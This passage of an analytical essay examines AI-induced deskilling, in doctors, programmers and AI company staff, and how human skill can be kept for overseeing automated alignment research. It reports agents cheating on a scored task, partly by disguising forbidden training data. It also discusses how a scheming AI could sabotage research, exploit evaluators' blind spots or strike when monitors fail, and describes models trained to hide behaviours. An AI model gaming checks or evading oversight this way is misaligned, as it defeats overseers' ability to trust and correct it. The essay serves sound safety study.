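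- **The waiting list:** Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening program on 1 January 2022, which let the clinics take more patients from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 diagnostic colonoscopies in the second period, with and without AI, compared with 795 in the first.
- **Luck in the first period:** The two clinics with the highest rates beforehand had the largest falls. An unusually good few months will tend to give way to more ordinary ones, with or without AI.
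- **Time spent looking:** The researchers had no record of how long doctors spent withdrawing the camera, when they do most of their searching. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, notes that this could have a large effect on the detection rate.

Doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of the examinations with AI, no better than the 28.4 per cent they had managed before they had it. Yet in randomised trials, AI raised the rate by about eight percentage points on average. Either the later patients had fewer adenomas to find, or the doctors had become worse at finding them even with AI's help. The figures fit both explanations, though Budzyń and colleagues lean towards the second.

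Three months is also a short time for doctors with an average of 28 years' experience to lose their skill at finding polyps. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors became less motivated and less focused when the AI was off. That would be more a lapse of attention than a loss of skill, and might be easier to reverse. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination did not change, so any decline mainly affected the detection of less dangerous growths.

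#### A trial that found no decline

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The doctors did 5,013 colonoscopies in total. The table shows how often they found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

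| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six with more than 1,000 previous colonoscopies | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven with 100 to 1,000 | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's performance changed significantly between the first phase and the last. The less experienced doctors seem to have kept some of their gain, but most of what they kept disappears after adjusting for differences between doctors, because those with low detection rates did few of the later examinations.

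The Norwegian results are consistent with a small decline, but not with one as large as the Polish study's best estimate. However, the two studies measured slightly different things. The Norwegian trial ignored polyps smaller than 5 millimetres, so it could have missed a decline in finding those. Its less experienced doctors may also have improved through ordinary practice during the roughly 17 months between the first and last phases, which could have hidden a loss of skill.

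Pedersen and colleagues also note that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Perhaps AI makes doctors less careful only while they expect to have it back soon. If so, they would recover if AI were permanently withdrawn, but they might still do badly in the first days after a failure, when a fallback skill matters most.

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review published in October, treats the Polish result as an early signal that needs confirmation. The nine main studies it appraises do not include the Norwegian trial, which would weaken the case further.

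### Programmers learning a new tool

Shen and Tamkin (*How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, 2026) tested whether people learn less when AI helps them. Tamkin works at Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, and Shen did the work as a fellow there. They recruited 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a library of ready-made code for programs that do several things at once. A randomly chosen half had an AI assistant that could answer questions or write the complete solution. Everyone could search the web.

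The programmers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks as fast as they could. Then, without AI, they took a quiz that tested whether they understood Trio's main ideas and could read and find mistakes in code that used it.

The group with AI averaged 50 per cent on the quiz and the group without it 67 per cent, according to Anthropic's summary. The programmers with AI finished about two minutes sooner on average, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The gap in scores was largest on questions about finding mistakes. Shen and Tamkin think this is because the programmers without AI had more mistakes of their own to fix. The typical programmer without AI ran into three errors during the tasks, compared with one for the typical programmer with AI.

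Random assignment makes this trial much stronger evidence of cause and effect than the Polish study. But it covers one library, about an hour of work and a quiz taken straight afterwards. The programmers earned a flat fee and had no need to use Trio again, so they had less reason to learn it than they would in a job. More than half had been coding for at least seven years, so the trial shows experienced people failing to pick up a new skill and doesn't test whether AI keeps beginners from becoming programmers.

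The assistant was also less capable than current tools. It worked through a chat window, so people had to decide what to ask and what to do with the answer. Shen and Tamkin expect people to learn even less from agents that do a whole task themselves.

#### How people used the assistant

Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the programmers' screens and sorted most of those who had AI into six groups.

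| What the programmer did | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had AI write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code alone | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Had AI write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
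| Repeatedly asked AI to fix or check the code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |

The 12 people in the first three rows averaged 69 per cent, about the same as the programmers without AI. The other 12 averaged 33 per cent. This suggests that people can still learn with AI if they use it to understand the work. But the programmers chose how to use the assistant, and those who asked for explanations may have been keener or more able to begin with. To find out, researchers would have to randomly assign people to different ways of using AI.

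The early pilots also showed how hard it can be to test people without AI. In the first, 35 per cent of the programmers who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. About a quarter still did after the researchers made the instructions stricter. Shen and Tamkin solved the problem by moving to another recruitment platform, where they could record participants' screens.

#### Other studies from 2026

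*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found a similar pattern with logic puzzles. People solved puzzles alone, then with AI available on request, then alone again. They asked for help more often when it cost them less, and those who asked did worse in the final round. But people who find puzzles hard may ask for more help, so this association is weaker evidence than Shen and Tamkin's trial.

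Neither experiment shows how much people learn over months of ordinary work. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains why this is hard to find out. Experiments can test what people can do without AI, but only on a small scale, while AI companies' huge collections of usage records do not show what users could have done alone. The paper does not conclude that AI is already eroding learning across society.

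### Can AI teach?

There is a reasonable case that AI helps people learn. It can explain something as soon as a person gets stuck, as often as they like, and it makes ideas easier to try out. Some engineers at Anthropic say it has sped up their learning and that they now take on kinds of programming they used to avoid.

Tests without AI support this case less. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026) pooled studies of programming and found that AI made programmers moderately more productive. Students showed significant learning gains only when they could still use AI in the test, which suggests that the tool improved their answers more than their skill. The less experienced Norwegian doctors similarly found more polyps with AI but did not clearly keep the improvement.

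Strong learners may be an exception. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. The researchers looked for signs of AI reliance in their practice records. Users with stronger signs improved more slowly, except for those who appeared on the team lists of two elite international contests. Among newer users who reached one of these contests, those whose practice had shifted most towards the pattern suggesting AI reliance tended to perform better without AI.

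AI may have helped these programmers, but the contests also select people who have learned well. Anyone who let AI replace their practice would be less likely to qualify for the elite group. A three-year Japanese study of colonoscopy, which Pedersen and colleagues discuss, had a similar result. After their hospital introduced AI, doctors who were already good at finding adenomas improved faster in examinations without it, while weaker doctors did not change significantly. As with the programmers, AI may not be the cause, because the stronger doctors might have improved anyway.

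Some AI products now have learning modes designed to make users think. Shen and Tamkin mention these modes as a possible remedy but did not test them in their trial.

### What staff at an AI company say

*How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a survey of 132 of the company's engineers and researchers and interviews with 53 of them. Respondents said they used Claude in 59 per cent of their daily work, up from 28 per cent a year earlier. More than half said they could fully delegate at most a fifth of their work, because they still had to guide the model and check its output.

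The company collected these answers in August 2025, and its models have improved a great deal since. A later analysis by Anthropic, covering October 2025 to April 2026, found that users of its coding agent spend an average of 20 hours a week with it.

Some of the staff worried about losing their skills. One said that when they debugged hard problems by hand, they read documents and code that weren't directly useful but helped them understand how the whole system worked. Claude now goes straight to the problem, so they learn less this way. Another used to explore all the settings of a new tool and could recall them instantly in conversation, but now has to ask AI.

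Relying on Claude may erode the coding skill that people need to supervise it. The report's term for this version of Bainbridge's argument is the "paradox of supervision". One engineer worried more about being unable to use AI safely than about being unable to work alone. Another compared their growing trust in Claude to using Google Maps, at first only for unfamiliar routes and eventually for the daily commute, following whatever route it suggests.

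A few engineers deliberately practise without AI. One occasionally solves a problem by hand even when Claude could do it easily, because "it helps me keep myself sharp." Navy navigators tended to drop this kind of voluntary practice when they got busy, and the engineer did not describe any way of checking whether it works.

Others saw no problem. One said their programming skills were fading but "could come back if they ever needed to". Research on relearning gives this some support, at least for people who once had the skill. A senior engineer who had learned to program "the hard way" said someone earlier in their career would need deliberate effort to keep improving.

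Newcomers may also be losing contact with experienced colleagues. Several people said they now took their questions to Claude first. One senior engineer was sad that junior staff asked for help less often, but thought they were getting better answers and learning faster. Claude's answers may not replace the questioning by colleagues that taught weapons designers judgement.

The survey shows what concerned the respondents, but not how common each concern was or whether anyone's skill had declined. The answers were not anonymous, and people with strong opinions about Claude may have been more likely to respond. Like Childs's private pilots, respondents may also have misjudged which of their skills had faded. Anthropic could have learned more by giving some of the same staff a supervised test without AI and repeating it a year later.

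### How much alignment research can AI do?

The survey covered engineers and researchers across the company, and much of it concerned programming. A study from August 2026 shows how much further AI can now go in alignment research itself. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, had AI agents look for ways to train ten kinds of bad behaviour out of small language models. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, and a team of five worked on each failure for up to 48 hours:

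1. Other agents first surveyed the published research and wrote a shared guide to existing methods.
2. Each agent chose a promising training method and described it in a short paper before seeing any results.
3. An automated monitor read the code and rejected methods that broke the rules, for example by training on the test questions or copying answers from a stronger model.
4. The agent trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one processor.
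5. A separate program scored the trained model on three to five safety tests and checked that its general abilities had not collapsed.
6. The agents saw one another's results and tried again.

The table shows how much of the gap the best method closed between the original model's score and a perfect score, as reported by Chen and colleagues.

| Failure | What the model does wrong | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|
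| Reward hacking | Exploits a flawed measure of success instead of doing what the user wants | 96% |
| Deception | States something it has internally represented as false | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in material it is processing | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Helps with a harmful request that someone has disguised | 67% |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | 60% |
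| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information when it should not | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions to gain an advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

For all ten failures, the leading method also improved the model's score on a test the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to larger models and mostly persisted when another AI system questioned the trained models in open-ended conversations. However, the models became worse at following detailed instructions in all ten cases, by about 10 to 12 percentage points in five of them. The check on general abilities allowed this because it was designed to catch only large losses.

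Chen and colleagues found cheating by the agents in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 per cent. Usually an agent had resubmitted the same model to try for a higher score by chance, but some agents tried to disguise forbidden training data. None of the winning methods came from cheating.

#### The comparison with human researchers

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 people for ideas. All had worked on technical AI safety for at least a year, two and a half years on average, and had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. Each had up to eight hours, and together they produced 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. The research team then implemented the ideas and scored them the same way as the agents' methods.

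On all seven failures, the agents found a method that beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours. But the people submitted their ideas without seeing any scores and could not revise them, while the agents tried roughly 150 methods per failure and learned from each result. Picking the best of so many attempts also favours the agents, because some scores are high by luck. For these reasons, Chen and colleagues do not treat the result as a direct comparison. A fairer comparison would give people the same feedback and enough time to use it.

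In a second experiment, the researchers started 30 runs from the human ideas and compared them with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. Both sets did about equally well. The agents still drew on human expertise, since they had all read the published research, but a new suggestion from an experienced researcher made no measurable difference.

#### From small models to a commercial one

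In an early test on a much larger model, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 try to improve an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours of Sonnet's work, the unfinished version scored 65 per cent on a safety audit of the ten failures. The released version, which had Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72 per cent. AI can therefore do a large part of this work on a commercial model, at least as measured by the audit.

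#### What the study leaves untested

AI can now propose, test and refine a method from start to finish when the failure it targets can be scored reliably. People still chose the failures, set the rules and decided which tests to trust. Before accepting a test, the researchers read about 25 of its questions and 25 of a model's answers.

The most important gap is in problems whose answers nobody can score. Chen and colleagues give two examples: supervising AI systems on tasks that people cannot judge well, and finding information that a model has learned but leaves out of its answers. An agent that learns by improving a score has no score to improve on these problems, and people may not notice its mistakes. The same applies to failures that nobody has yet discovered. Other failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days, so each experiment would take far longer than the 30-minute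 training runs in this study. Chen and colleagues also did not test whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

### Lost skills and skills that matter less

The study did not test whether researchers' abilities had declined, but it suggests that one of their skills, devising training methods to fix well-measured failures, has become less useful. It may be sensible for researchers to stop practising it, much as programmers stopped managing memory by hand when newer languages did it for them. One Anthropic engineer rejected the idea of "getting rusty" because it assumes that coding will one day go back to how it was.

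That argument is weaker for skills people need to check AI's work. In the Anthropic interviews, a security engineer described a clever solution from Claude that was dangerous in a way only someone with experience would have recognised. Finding mistakes in code is one of these skills, and it is where the programmers who used AI in Shen and Tamkin's study fell furthest behind those who worked without it.

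A laboratory could tell the difference by testing its researchers on two kinds of task. They would design and run a small experiment without AI, then use AI as they normally do to review research containing planted errors. If they got worse only at the first, they would have lost a fallback skill but could still supervise AI. If they also missed more of the planted errors, the loss would already be affecting their everyday work. The laboratory should report new recruits' results separately, since an average could hide that they had never learned to do either.

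## What carries over to alignment research, and where does the comparison fail?

Alignment researchers need a fallback skill only if they might one day have to work without AI or check the work of an AI they no longer trust. Navigators face a definite threat, such as an enemy who jams GPS. The threat to automated alignment research is harder to see, because the AI may keep producing research that looks good but is wrong.

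### How automated alignment research could fail

Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, argues that people should try very hard to automate it. There may be a great deal of work to do quickly, and human researchers are slow and scarce. He also describes three main ways in which the attempt could fail:

- **Evaluation:** People cannot tell good research from bad. The AI may play to its assessors' biases, cheat on their tests or produce work that nobody knows what to make of.
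- **Scheming:** The AI secretly works against its developers. It may sabotage research, or withhold good research that it could have done.
- **Resources:** The developers run short of time, computing power, staff or examples of expert work.

If evaluation fails or an AI is found to be scheming, people might have to recheck research they had already accepted. But if the problem is a shortage of time, handing the work back to human researchers would make it worse, because they are slower.

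Some research is easier to check than the rest. In the August 2026 study of automated researchers, people could see whether a safety score had gone up. In ordinary experimental science, people also have to interpret the results, but later experiments can prove their interpretations wrong. Carlsmith worries most about what he calls conceptual research, such as an overall argument that a model is safe. People may have to judge such an argument without a decisive test. They can then only think about it and debate it, and people have a poor record of reaching agreement that way.

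In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue that AI could badly mislead people even if it is not scheming. They criticise a plan in which each generation of AI helps to research whether the next one is safe. People and AI then combine the research into an overall safety assessment, an estimate of how likely it is that the new system is not scheming.

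That estimate could be wrong because nobody catches an error in a piece of research. Even if every piece is sound, the estimate could be wrong because the people combining them treat them as independent when they all rest on one assumption. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers that assume the same theory of how AI agents behave.

Suppose, for illustration, that a system seems equally likely to be scheming or not, and each paper doubles the odds that it is not. Ten independent papers would raise those odds to 1,024 to 1, leaving about a 0.1 per cent chance of scheming. If the ten papers together provide no more evidence than one, the odds are only 2 to 1 and the chance of scheming is 33 per cent.

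Human researchers make both kinds of error too. Bowkis and colleagues expect AI's errors to be harder to catch, partly because training rewards research that looks right to human judges, so the remaining errors will tend to be ones the judges miss. AI agents can also make mistakes that a reviewer would not think to look for. For example, an agent might put the word "scheming" in the name of a test file, and the model being tested could infer the test's purpose from it.

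In most sciences, further work eventually exposes mistakes. Most nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible "aether", until experiments and Einstein's theory changed their minds. Alignment researchers may not have that long, because an overoptimistic assessment could lead a company to deploy a dangerous system before anyone finds the error.

This argument is mostly about future systems, and Bowkis and colleagues accept that many of today's errors are relatively easy to catch. If they are right that later errors will be harder to catch, people will first need to be able to notice that something is wrong, because people don't take work back from a machine that seems to be doing it well.

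### Compulsory practice and measurement

Navigators and airlines tended to neglect practice that nobody enforced. In a research group, the counterpart of the nuclear rules would be a minimum amount of work without AI. Gan and Gan suggest borrowing from those rules a minimum volume of unaided checking, a regular unaided test, and a supervised return for reviewers who fall below the minimum. They would base the minimum on the share of errors reviewers must be able to catch, rather than on hours.

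There is good evidence that people stop practising when practice is optional, and nuclear power shows that rules can make them practise. Compulsory practice might also preserve research skill, but that is an inference from jobs with more settled procedures. A company that set its own rule would also be tempted to relax it whenever a competitor got ahead.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes a test with consequences. Independent auditors would choose a piece of an AI company's research or engineering and question the people responsible for it, at short notice and for perhaps 90 minutes. The staff could use AI to find and display their work, but not to answer the questions. For every important aspect of the work, at least one staff member would have to explain what the team did and why.

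If nobody could, the company would have to pause any release that depended on the work until someone understood it. A team that put off the meeting too long would face the same pause.

Bodkin and colleagues give some evidence that people's understanding of their work is already declining. Anthropic reported that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's research and development work in August 2026, meaning that Claude did most of a task from a general request while a person supervised. One employee said there were days when "everything breaks and I don't understand why".

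They also counted reviewers' comments on open-source AI projects. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, comments per thousand lines fell to 36 per cent of their earlier rate on code with signs of AI use, and to 46 per cent on other code. The drop suggests that reviewers are paying less attention, but comment counts don't measure what reviewers understand.

A company needs more audits when failures are rarer. If a quarter of its projects would fail an audit, 17 random audits give a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one of them. If one in 20 would fail, reaching the same chance takes 90 audits. Bodkin and colleagues have not yet tried the audits at a laboratory, and they say their grading rules need refinement.

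An audit mainly tests whether people can explain their work, and someone may explain an analysis fluently without noticing its flaw. Private pilots' written exam scores were likewise unrelated to their errors in the air. Planting errors tests more directly whether people notice flaws. Gan and Gan suggest taking analyses that experts have already verified and adding faults such as an unsuitable statistical test or training data that overlaps with the test data.

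Such a test needs many cases. Gan and Gan calculate that 100 flawed and 100 sound cases would distinguish a group far below a strict standard from one that met it, but would be too few to detect a small decline between two tests. So although there are strong reasons in principle to measure skill, a research group may struggle to do it precisely.

### Surprise

A research group could plant errors in ordinary work so that reviewers don't know when they are being tested, as long as someone keeps a list of the errors and removes them before anyone relies on the results.

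*Preparing for Automated Alignment* describes a similar proposal to give AI safety researchers faulty output, or a faulty model, without telling them it is faulty. If they missed fairly simple flaws, nobody should expect them to catch complex ones. The author now thinks that the plan mostly doesn't work in its current form but that a similar approach might.

Experiments with pilots support unpredictable practice fairly well, though they were small and the benefit did not extend to a different kind of fault. Researchers who learn to spot errors planted by colleagues may likewise be no better at spotting the unfamiliar errors of an AI. Bowkis and colleagues suggest an exercise that might help, since the errors would at least come from a machine. One team tells an AI agent to hide errors in a collection of papers, and another team tries to find them with AI's help.

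A group should also vary the subject. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, experts are especially likely to rely too much on AI when the work is slightly outside their own field.

### Live projects and newcomers

Weapons designers said they learned judgement on projects where a test could prove them wrong. A research group could reserve some small projects for people to carry out without AI, from the first idea to the final result.

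Live projects would be much easier to run in alignment research than in weapons design. Carlsmith calls experimental alignment research "an unusually empowered empirical discipline", because researchers can look inside a model, change it and see the effect at computer speed. But the evidence that live projects preserve judgement is weaker than the evidence for surprise, since it comes largely from weapons designers who wanted to keep testing.

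Bowkis and colleagues suggest giving AI agents the notes, meeting records and code from a completed project, to compare how well agents and people continue it. A group could also use these records to train its staff. A researcher would read up to a certain date, decide what to do next, and then find out what happened.

Newcomers probably need such projects most. According to *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), those who let AI plan their experiments may not learn what makes evidence decisive, and those who let it answer their critics may not learn to reason from criticism. *Are Researchers Being Replaced by Artificial Intelligence?* (2026) warns of a generation that can operate scientific tools but lacks the logic to question them.

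*Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) suggests that students should run experiments and reproduce known results even when a model has already predicted the outcome accurately. A laboratory could ask the same of recruits before letting them supervise AI.

These warnings are predictions. The trial in which programmers learned less with AI supports them over about an hour, but cannot show what happens over a career. Waiting for better evidence is risky, because there are few experienced people to teach the next generation. By 2025 there were only about 600 full-time researchers on catastrophic risks from AI, going by the estimates in Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?*

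### Skill outside the company

The Navy rebuilt its teaching of celestial navigation with help from a civilian academy that had never stopped teaching it. Universities, government institutes and independent auditors could provide a similar reserve of skills for AI companies. They would need access to the newest systems to stay useful. Bodkin and colleagues report that Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to giving outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. But few outside organisations have the necessary expertise, and they depend mainly on the companies' voluntary cooperation.

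The Navy's experience is good evidence that outsiders can help restore a skill. But a licensing exam had kept that skill alive at the academy, and alignment researchers have no equivalent.

Outside researchers also use AI. If universities rely on the same few models as the companies, researchers at both may lose skills at the same time. A more dependable reserve would include some people whose job is to keep working without AI, and who are tested regularly to check that they still can.

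### An illustrative drill

The following invented drill shows how a research group might combine several of these lessons. It borrows from *AuditBench*, for which Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 language models with hidden behaviours. Each model has one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring a particular country, and extra training makes it less likely to confess.

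1. A control team chooses a model. Half the time the model has a hidden flaw, and half the time it is an ordinary one. The control team records the answer where the investigators cannot see it.
2. Five investigators receive the model and an AI-written report which concludes that it is safe. They have five working days. They can question the model and write their own code, but cannot ask another AI to plan tests or interpret results.
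3. Every evening each investigator privately writes down a best guess and how confident they are. These notes will show whether someone had the right answer and the group talked them out of it.
4. The control team watches in silence, like the second team on the USS *Essex*. It steps in only if the investigators exceed a fixed computing budget or are about to affect a system outside the exercise. An intervention counts as a failure.
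5. On the last afternoon the investigators name one flaw or report that they found none, and give their evidence. They also decide whether they would release the model, hold it back or ask for more time.
6. The control team reveals the answer, and everyone goes through the clues that the investigators missed.

The sound models let the group count false alarms as well as missed flaws.

Reactor operators spend about one week in six in training. At that rate, a research group of 60 would have 10 people in training at any time. They could form two teams of five and complete about 104 investigations a year, half of them on flawed models. Training for one week a quarter would take the equivalent of 4.6 full-time researchers and allow 48 investigations a year. Neither staffing figure includes the control team.

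Even the more expensive schedule would take about two years to produce the 100 flawed and 100 sound cases in Gan and Gan's calculation. In the first months, a group would learn more from discussing what each team missed than from average scores. A team that found 6 of 10 flaws could plausibly have a true success rate anywhere from 25% to nearly 90%.

AI agents provide a rough comparison for human investigators. Sheshadri and colleagues tested an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a model from 2025. It identified the flaw in 35.5 per cent of attempts using ordinary conversation, and in 58.0 per cent with the best extra tool. But the agent could make ten guesses, so humans with only one would face a harder test. They would also soon need new flaws to investigate, because anyone can look up the 14 in AuditBench.

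### Where the comparison fails

#### The stars stay put

A sailor who learned to use a sextant in 1990 could teach the same method 25 years later. Research methods change much faster, and Bowkis and colleagues expect AI agents eventually to invent their own methods and measures. They think safety assessments will then drift towards concepts unfamiliar to people. Researchers who had kept practising the methods of 2026 might be unable to follow the work they were supposed to check.

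This is a good reason not to preserve particular techniques for their own sake. General skills, such as designing a fair comparison or spotting a conclusion that the data do not support, should last longer. But a group would still have to revise its drills often, which makes decline harder to measure, because a fall in scores after a revision could mean either that the researchers had become worse or that the drill had become harder.

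#### A wrong result raises no alarm

Failures can be harder to notice in alignment research than in navigation. A crew often knows when it has lost its satellite signal, although the officers of the *Royal Majesty* did not. A subtly wrong research result, however, can look the same as a right one. GPS also does not adapt to its users, whereas training can teach an AI to produce errors that its particular judges overlook.

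A scheming AI could also choose when to act. Gan and Gan point out that an attacker would strike at the start of an interruption, when an automated checker has just failed and the human reviewers are least ready.

Navigators can compare a sextant reading with GPS every day. For a similar check, researchers would have to repeat part of the AI's work independently, even when nothing seemed wrong. Repeating a random sample would take a lot of work, but it could expose errors that nobody suspected, which a drill for an announced emergency cannot do.

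#### A ship needs only a position

The *Essex* crew's task of finding one ship on the ocean did not get harder over time, whereas alignment researchers have to keep up with systems that are becoming more capable. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* suggests that AIs about as able as top human experts might work more than 30 times faster than people. If so, 60 of them could do in 12 days what 60 people do in a year, even without running more copies.

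Preserved human skill is therefore of little use as a replacement for automated research if AI development continues at full speed, but it would be much more useful during a pause. Carlsmith lists a long global pause, in which people continue the research themselves, among the alternatives to automating it, though he thinks it unwise to count on one.

People also need less skill when they can pause, as in Gan and Gan's model. A ship's crew in mid-ocean cannot wait for GPS to come back before steering, but a company can usually postpone a release.

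#### No simulator knows the answer

Engineers can build a reactor simulator because they understand how a reactor behaves, but nobody can build one that gives the right answer to an open research problem. AuditBench has an answer for each model only because it planted the flaw. A flaw that developed by itself might be harder to find or leave different traces.

Completed research can also supply problems with known answers for drills, but these are probably easier than the problems that remain, because people managed to solve them. Drills can cover well-measured failures and ordinary experiments quite thoroughly. They are least able to test the conceptual judgements that worry Carlsmith most, such as whether a large body of evidence justifies trusting a new system.

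A research group that had lost its judgement might get no signal as clear as the Fogbank team's unusable material.

### The case against preserving the skill

Some researchers expect human skill to lose most of its value soon. Redwood Research argues that people will find it increasingly impractical to avoid deferring to AI. Under what it calls full deference, AIs would do virtually all the work of developing and aligning their successors, and would also make strategic decisions. It thinks this is probably the best available strategy if developers are in a great hurry and cannot get more time. Redwood's chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, told Transformer that humanity might otherwise be "left in the dust".

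If that is right, the drills would require a large sacrifice. A group that gave up the equivalent of 10 of its 60 researchers would do less work on making AI trustworthy during the few years when human work on that problem still counts. Carlsmith also regards a shortage of time and effort as an extremely serious danger.

Practice could also make people overconfident. This worry follows from Bowkis and colleagues' argument that flawed research could survive extensive human checks, although they do not discuss drills. A company might cite its reviewers' high scores as a reason to trust a safety assessment, even though the scores cover only errors that somebody knew how to plant. Regulators and the public might then rely on human review that does well in exercises but misses important errors in real research.

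Without practice, people in alignment research could also become complacent. Carlsmith concedes that talk of leaving alignment to AI could obscure how much people still have to do. *Preparing for Automated Alignment* warns that a handover to AI might seem fine at first. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) says that companies might employ fewer human researchers, and that those who remain could lose the detailed understanding they need to spot errors.

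### Would a smaller skill be enough?

Redwood Research's case for full deference to AIs still leaves people with a lot of work to do before the handover. It mostly assumes that someone has already dealt with scheming, and it calls buying more time highly preferable to a rushed handover. It also allows for partial deference, in which people keep doing tasks such as strategy until AIs can do them well.

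Somebody must also decide when an AI is ready to do safety research independently. Researchers told the publication Transformer that they knew of no public test of whether a model is aligned enough for this, and no agreement on what would be good enough. An AI can help people decide, but they would be unwise to rely on its assessment of itself.

People may be able to make this decision without being able to do all the research themselves, but they would need to spot serious errors and know when to stop. Bodkin and colleagues defend such a standard. They call their audits "an early warning and a safety brake" and would not require researchers to explain the inner causes of a model's behaviour, which the field does not yet understand.

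Someone who only has to decide whether to stop can also err on the side of caution. Gan and Gan assume that reviewers wrongly flag 5 per cent of sound work, which gives their figure of 21.5 per cent for errors caught when the strongest checker fails. If reviewers wrongly flag 20 per cent, they catch 50.6 per cent of errors with no more skill.

That is a large improvement, but it still misses half the errors. To catch 99 per cent of errors while flagging only 5 per cent of sound work, reviewers would need 6.3 times the capability kept by the organisation with a middling checker. Gan and Gan conclude that when the standard is this strict, second checkers, delays and suspensions must provide more of the protection.

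The skill of reviewing research may also be hard to separate from the skill of doing it. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* argues that people need tacit knowledge to evaluate an AI's unexpected results, and that they acquire it by doing research. Bainbridge made much the same point about operators who only monitor automated systems. If so, reviewers would have to keep doing some research themselves, though much less than they would need to replace the AI.

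*AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* (2025) is more ambitious. It advocates building AI that works with human researchers and improves their abilities, and argues that this would be faster as well as safer. Researchers would then need less separate practice, because they would learn during their normal work. The results for programmers who used AI to understand their code are somewhat encouraging, but those programmers chose to work that way, and a group under pressure may prefer to let the AI do the work.

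For the next few years, the smaller skill seems worth maintaining if people practise on recent AI research and somebody measures how much they miss. The argument weakens as AI's work moves beyond what people can follow. It also depends on researchers having the authority to delay a release when they find a serious flaw in a safety assessment, even when the AI disagrees and a competitor is ahead.
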